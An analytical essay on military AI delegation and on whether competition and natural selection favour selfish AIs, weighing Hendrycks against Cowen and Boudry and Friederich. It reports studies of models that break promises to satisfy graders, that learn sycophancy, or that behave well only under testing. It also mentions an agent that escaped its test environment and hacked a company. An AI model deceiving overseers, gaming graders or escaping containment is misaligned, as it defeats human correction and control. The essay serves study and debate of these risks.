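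Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The appeals court ruled on Hegseth's authority and did not decide whether autonomous weapons are safe. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November.

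Rivals accepted the main term that Anthropic had refused. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its model on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within about a day of Trump's order. Its published terms allow "all lawful purposes" but bar the Pentagon from using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not generally require a person in the loop and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI also planned to run its models only in the cloud, which would keep them off the weapons themselves.

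This supports the claim that a careful company loses business to less demanding ones. But the pressure came from a powerful customer, not from a defeat in battle. The Pentagon also did not ask to give control to an AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, insisted that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon removed an outside limit on how much its officers may delegate to AI. Whether they delegate more depends on what commanders want.

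### Would commanders give up control?

Commanders have good reasons not to give up control of their weapons. A weapon that ignores orders may hit their own troops or start a fight they did not choose, so an army that loses control of its weapons will often lose battles. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 reflects this concern. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask for further instructions.

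This is a strong reply to the idea that armies will hand over whatever they can to AI. It works best for weapons that fail often enough for testers to notice, since a weapon with a long clean record can still have a rare fault. The military leaders in "Automated Warfare" also want control, but they give it up because they fear a surprise attack more than losing control.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a way to make predictions more easily. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgment about which outcomes are worth having, and both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. Businesses often have plenty of data and a clear goal, but in war enemies hide and deceive, tactics change, and commanders may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. An army that automates under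 those conditions does so too early, and an enemy can exploit this by feeding it misleading data.

If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, competition will often favour the army that keeps people in charge. Their argument and the speed argument both imply that machines can take over missile defence, where the goal is clear and the data are fairly good. The two arguments conflict over retaliation against a suspected surprise attack. In Petrov's case the data were bad and the stakes enormous. Goldfarb and Lindsay would most want a person to decide under those conditions, but leaders also have the least time to do so.

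Leaders can write rules for retaliation in advance, when they have time to think, but this helps only a little because nobody can correct a wrong rule in the minutes when it applies. Removing the need to decide quickly is better. A country whose nuclear submarines can survive a first strike can wait to find out whether an attack is real, so it has much less reason to let a machine decide. Faster AI weakens human control most in countries whose forces could not survive a first strike.

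### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks later joined Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in proposing a way to restrain the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others by building far more powerful AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Knowing this deters each state from trying.

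In the model above, a credible threat of sabotage makes automating alone less attractive. If the threat cut the lone automator's chance of victory from 99% to 70%, K would have to be below 1.3, rather than 3.91, for automating to be the better choice whatever the rival does. Far fewer leaders would then have a reason to start automating.

But the threat works only against something rivals can find and damage, such as a giant data centre. Software spread across thousands of drones and headquarters is not a plausible target, and no single upgrade to it looks like a bid for dominance. The same paper urges the United States to secure its supply of drones and to bring AI into command, though with care. The proposal might therefore delay the most powerful AIs while armies kept handing ordinary decisions to the AIs they already had.

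The proposal also does little about accidents. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote in their 2023 paper, warned that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". A state that expects sabotage has a reason to automate its cyber defences, and a false alarm in those defences could set off the kind of retaliation the proposal is meant to prevent.

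## Would natural selection favour selfish AIs?

Handing decisions to AIs would matter less if the AIs served people well. Hendrycks expects that they won't, based on two premises. The first is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AIs. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if no developer intends this.

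### Three conditions

Natural selection does not require genes. It occurs whenever three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three.

He expects many different AIs rather than a single one, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Developers build new AIs from old ones. Even when they train one from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before, and they imitate their rivals. Microsoft, for example, retired its browser Internet Explorer in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. AIs also differ in fitness, meaning how widely people or other AIs copy them, imitate them or keep them in use.

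It is hard to deny that AIs meet these conditions, but this establishes very little, because Hendrycks's conclusion depends on which traits spread. His own list of things that evolve this way includes musical genres, legal systems and car designs, and he doesn't think all of them are dangerous.

### What "selfish" covers

Behaviour can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without any selfish motive. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner and so leaves more cubs of his own, though he need not understand any of this. Hendrycks also measures selfishness by the spread of copies of information rather than by welfare. A worker bee that dies defending its hive is altruistic as an individual, but its death helps relatives that carry much of the same genetic information. By the same reasoning, he calls AIs selfish if they help one another but not people.

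Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is very broad. It covers an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if the AI has no concept of a person. Selfish AIs in this sense may already be spreading, but one could say the same of power looms. The alarming conclusion is about AIs that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off, and evidence that AIs are replacing workers is not evidence that those traits will spread.

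Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks argues that this would not protect people from selfish AIs. Animals often help others that can return the favour. He thinks AIs far more capable than people would gain little from cooperating with them, much as people gain little from cooperating with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit to a sibling must be more than twice the helper's loss. A person and an AI have a relatedness of effectively zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough to meet this condition. Kinship would instead lead AIs to favour one another.

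The point about kinship seems right, but the point about reciprocity leaves out something people can still offer. As long as people decide which AIs to copy and run, they control the AIs' fitness, so AIs that treat people badly can be selected against whether or not they care about being copied.

### What a 10% advantage does

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes under selection. In its simple form, where w is fitness and z is the trait:

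change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The simple form of the equation assumes that each copy keeps the trait of its original. The full equation adds a second term for changes in the trait between original and copy, such as when a developer corrects a fault in the next version.

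Hendrycks mentions the equation without writing it out, but it applies to his example of two AIs, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. Let z be 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second, and let the two start with equal shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI of the first kind leaves one copy per generation and each of the second leaves 1.1 on average because it has more options. The covariance between z and fitness is 0.025 and the average fitness is 1.05, so the second kind's share rises by 0.025/1.05, from 50% to 52.4%. It reaches 72% after 10 generations and 99% after 50.

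However, people may catch some of the lawbreaking AIs and withdraw them before anyone copies them.

| Lawbreaking AIs withdrawn each generation | Copies left, against 1 for the law-abiding kind | Share after 10 generations | Share after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 72% | 99% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 61% | 90% |
| 9.1% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 18% | 0.90 | 26% | Under 1% |

The advantage disappears once people withdraw about 9% of lawbreaking AIs. If they withdraw 18%, lawbreaking AIs are at a disadvantage of about 10% and nearly die out. Which row is closest to the truth depends on regulators, courts, customers and how well the AIs conceal what they do, and can't be worked out from the equation.

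The length of a generation also matters. If each generation is a commercial release and a new one comes out every three months, 10 generations take two and a half years, which gives a regulator some time to act. Hendrycks thinks many generations could eventually pass within minutes, once AIs develop and modify other AIs. People would then have almost no chance to raise the catch rate before the lawbreaking kind took over.

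### People as breeders

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion without building a model. One of the two features Cowen wanted in such a model was that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He argued that AIs should therefore evolve to please people, at least for a while, and doubted that most people want ruthless assistants any more than ruthless employees.

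This is a serious omission in Hendrycks's argument. In the example above, if customers liked honest AIs enough to buy 10% more of them, lawbreaking would give no advantage. But an AI can please its owner by bending the law in ways that harm someone else. It can also please people by flattering them, and Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread.

Cowen's other feature is a contract between a person and an AI, of the sort economists study when one party works for another who can't observe everything it does. He suggests that such contracts might work perfectly if AIs are indifferent to risk, and tolerably well if they are averse to it. The textbook contract for an agent that is indifferent to risk, though, lets the agent pay a fixed fee and keep all the profit, which is close to selling it the business. Such a contract might produce excellent work, but it would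 give the AI the control that people were trying to keep.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They argue that Hendrycks then wrongly treats this minimal sense of natural selection as if it were blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces and which tends to produce selfish creatures. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to this kind of domestication, in which people decide which variants reproduce. For example, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

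They also point out that AI companies borrow from one another and make large changes at once, whereas evolution in nature mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. These differences weaken the biological analogy, but they don't make AI development safer, and borrowing could help a harmful but profitable trait spread faster.

Hendrycks had already considered the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix and rejected it as unproductive. He argues that developers do choose, but competition limits what they can choose without falling behind. When a person selects an AI for its competitiveness, the process is in effect natural selection.

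Boudry and Friederich are right that the distinction matters for predicting traits, whatever one calls the process. But Hendrycks's point about competition still holds, because breeders produce what they or their customers want, which may not be good for anyone else. A breeder has much less reason to get rid of a dog that bites only strangers than one that bites its owner. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects the deadliest AIs is domesticating them too.

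### Aviation, the Pinto and the 737 MAX

A dangerous technology can become safer while companies compete over it. Airlines compete fiercely, yet deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over about twenty years. Hendrycks himself cites this figure when he argues for similar regulation of AI. Boudry and Friederich attribute aviation's progress to better engineering, regulation and passengers' demand for safety. An airline with a poor safety record can lose customers. They note that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

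The Ford Pinto is a counterexample. Its buyers also wanted to stay alive, but they could not see in the showroom that its fuel tank was a risk. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Ford's president at the time liked to say "Safety doesn't sell". Safety can't affect sales much if buyers can't tell which car is safer.

Aviation had a failure of this kind in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings had repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had been hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, and the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Both crashes happened outside the United States, so neither would count in the American figures. Regulators around the world selected against the dangerous design by grounding the aircraft, but only after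 the second crash.

These cases suggest that competition makes a product safer if its dangers are visible, its maker bears the losses and someone can withdraw it. Plane crashes meet these conditions better than most harms from AI would. If an AI misleads regulators or makes its owner dependent on it, the damage may be hard to notice or may fall on other people. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a plane or a reactor and is more opaque, but they see no reason why this should favour selfishness in particular. That is fair, but their historical cases give little reason to expect competition to remove selfish behaviour that is profitable and hard to detect.

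### Bad traits that pass the tests

Hendrycks's other reply to the idea of domestication is that clever agents can hide the traits people select against. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because many people behave badly only when they expect to get away with it. An AI could likewise behave well during testing and badly after release.

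Boudry and Friederich object that this argument risks becoming circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection is already selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. They say a Darwinian explanation would need many generations of AIs, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever stopping the trend.

The objection works against an AI that deliberately hides its aims, but it is weaker against bad behaviour that happens to escape the tests. Suppose that 10 of 100 AIs misbehave and that tests catch 8 of them. Developers discard those 8 and copy the remaining 92, of which 2 misbehave. The tests have cut misbehaviour from 10% to about 2%, but the kind that remains is the kind they can't catch. No AI had to plan to evade the tests, just as a moth does not plan its camouflage. The example does not explain why any of the AIs misbehaved.

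Research suggests that training can produce such traits. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

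A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they stated that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The trend varied by task, and these were not finished products, but nobody had set out to train the model to follow the grader against its developers.

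This evidence weakens the charge of circularity. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Training therefore cannot penalise the second model, and the problem can arise without an earlier generation of selfish AIs. However, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions discussed graders openly in 30–32% of transcripts from their tests, so the trait was not entirely hidden.

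A trait can spread in training without helping the model to score well. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation for language models, treating a model's possible answers as the population. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which a user suggested an answer, and rewarded it only for getting the sum right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing with the user had spread because it coincided with being right often enough. In a simpler simulation, traits that coincided with low reward became rarer, so the same mathematics also describes how training can remove a bad trait.

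Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common in training. Variety may be one such pressure, since more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. A trick that works in one of a hundred training environments earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them.

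Developers can also select for good traits. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and the model improved on several other tests of good behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien got the same result with one open model but much weaker results with others, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. This is much how Boudry and Friederich would expect domestication to work, though it does not yet work reliably.

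Selection in training is only indirect evidence about selection in a market. In training, behaviours compete within a single model and one developer controls the reward, whereas in a market whole products compete for buyers and no single company decides what buyers reward. The two processes can favour different behaviours. A model that learns to fool the automatic tests of its code may score well in training and then lose customers when the code fails, though flattery might succeed in both. The training studies help to explain how bad variants arise, but whether those variants spread depends on who buys them and who detects their faults.

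### If people stop choosing

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, blind selection could make them selfish and dangerous. In the later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents for this reason, though he maintains that current AIs have no drives of their own and have so far been completely domesticated.

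A reader replied by citing a recent incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident makes it harder to assume that developers can always contain an AI. But natural selection would also require a population of escaped AIs that kept making copies, with differences that affected which copies lasted.

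People could also lose control of selection even if no AI escapes. A laboratory can delegate the choice of which AI to build next, and it faces the same competitive pressure to delegate this as any other decision. Its staff might still sign off on each release after AIs had proposed the designs, run the tests and discarded the failures. Boudry and Friederich reply that AIs directing their own development would be selecting with foresight, so there is no reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection produces. But the AIs would use that foresight to pursue their own aims, so it would protect people only if those aims were already good for people.
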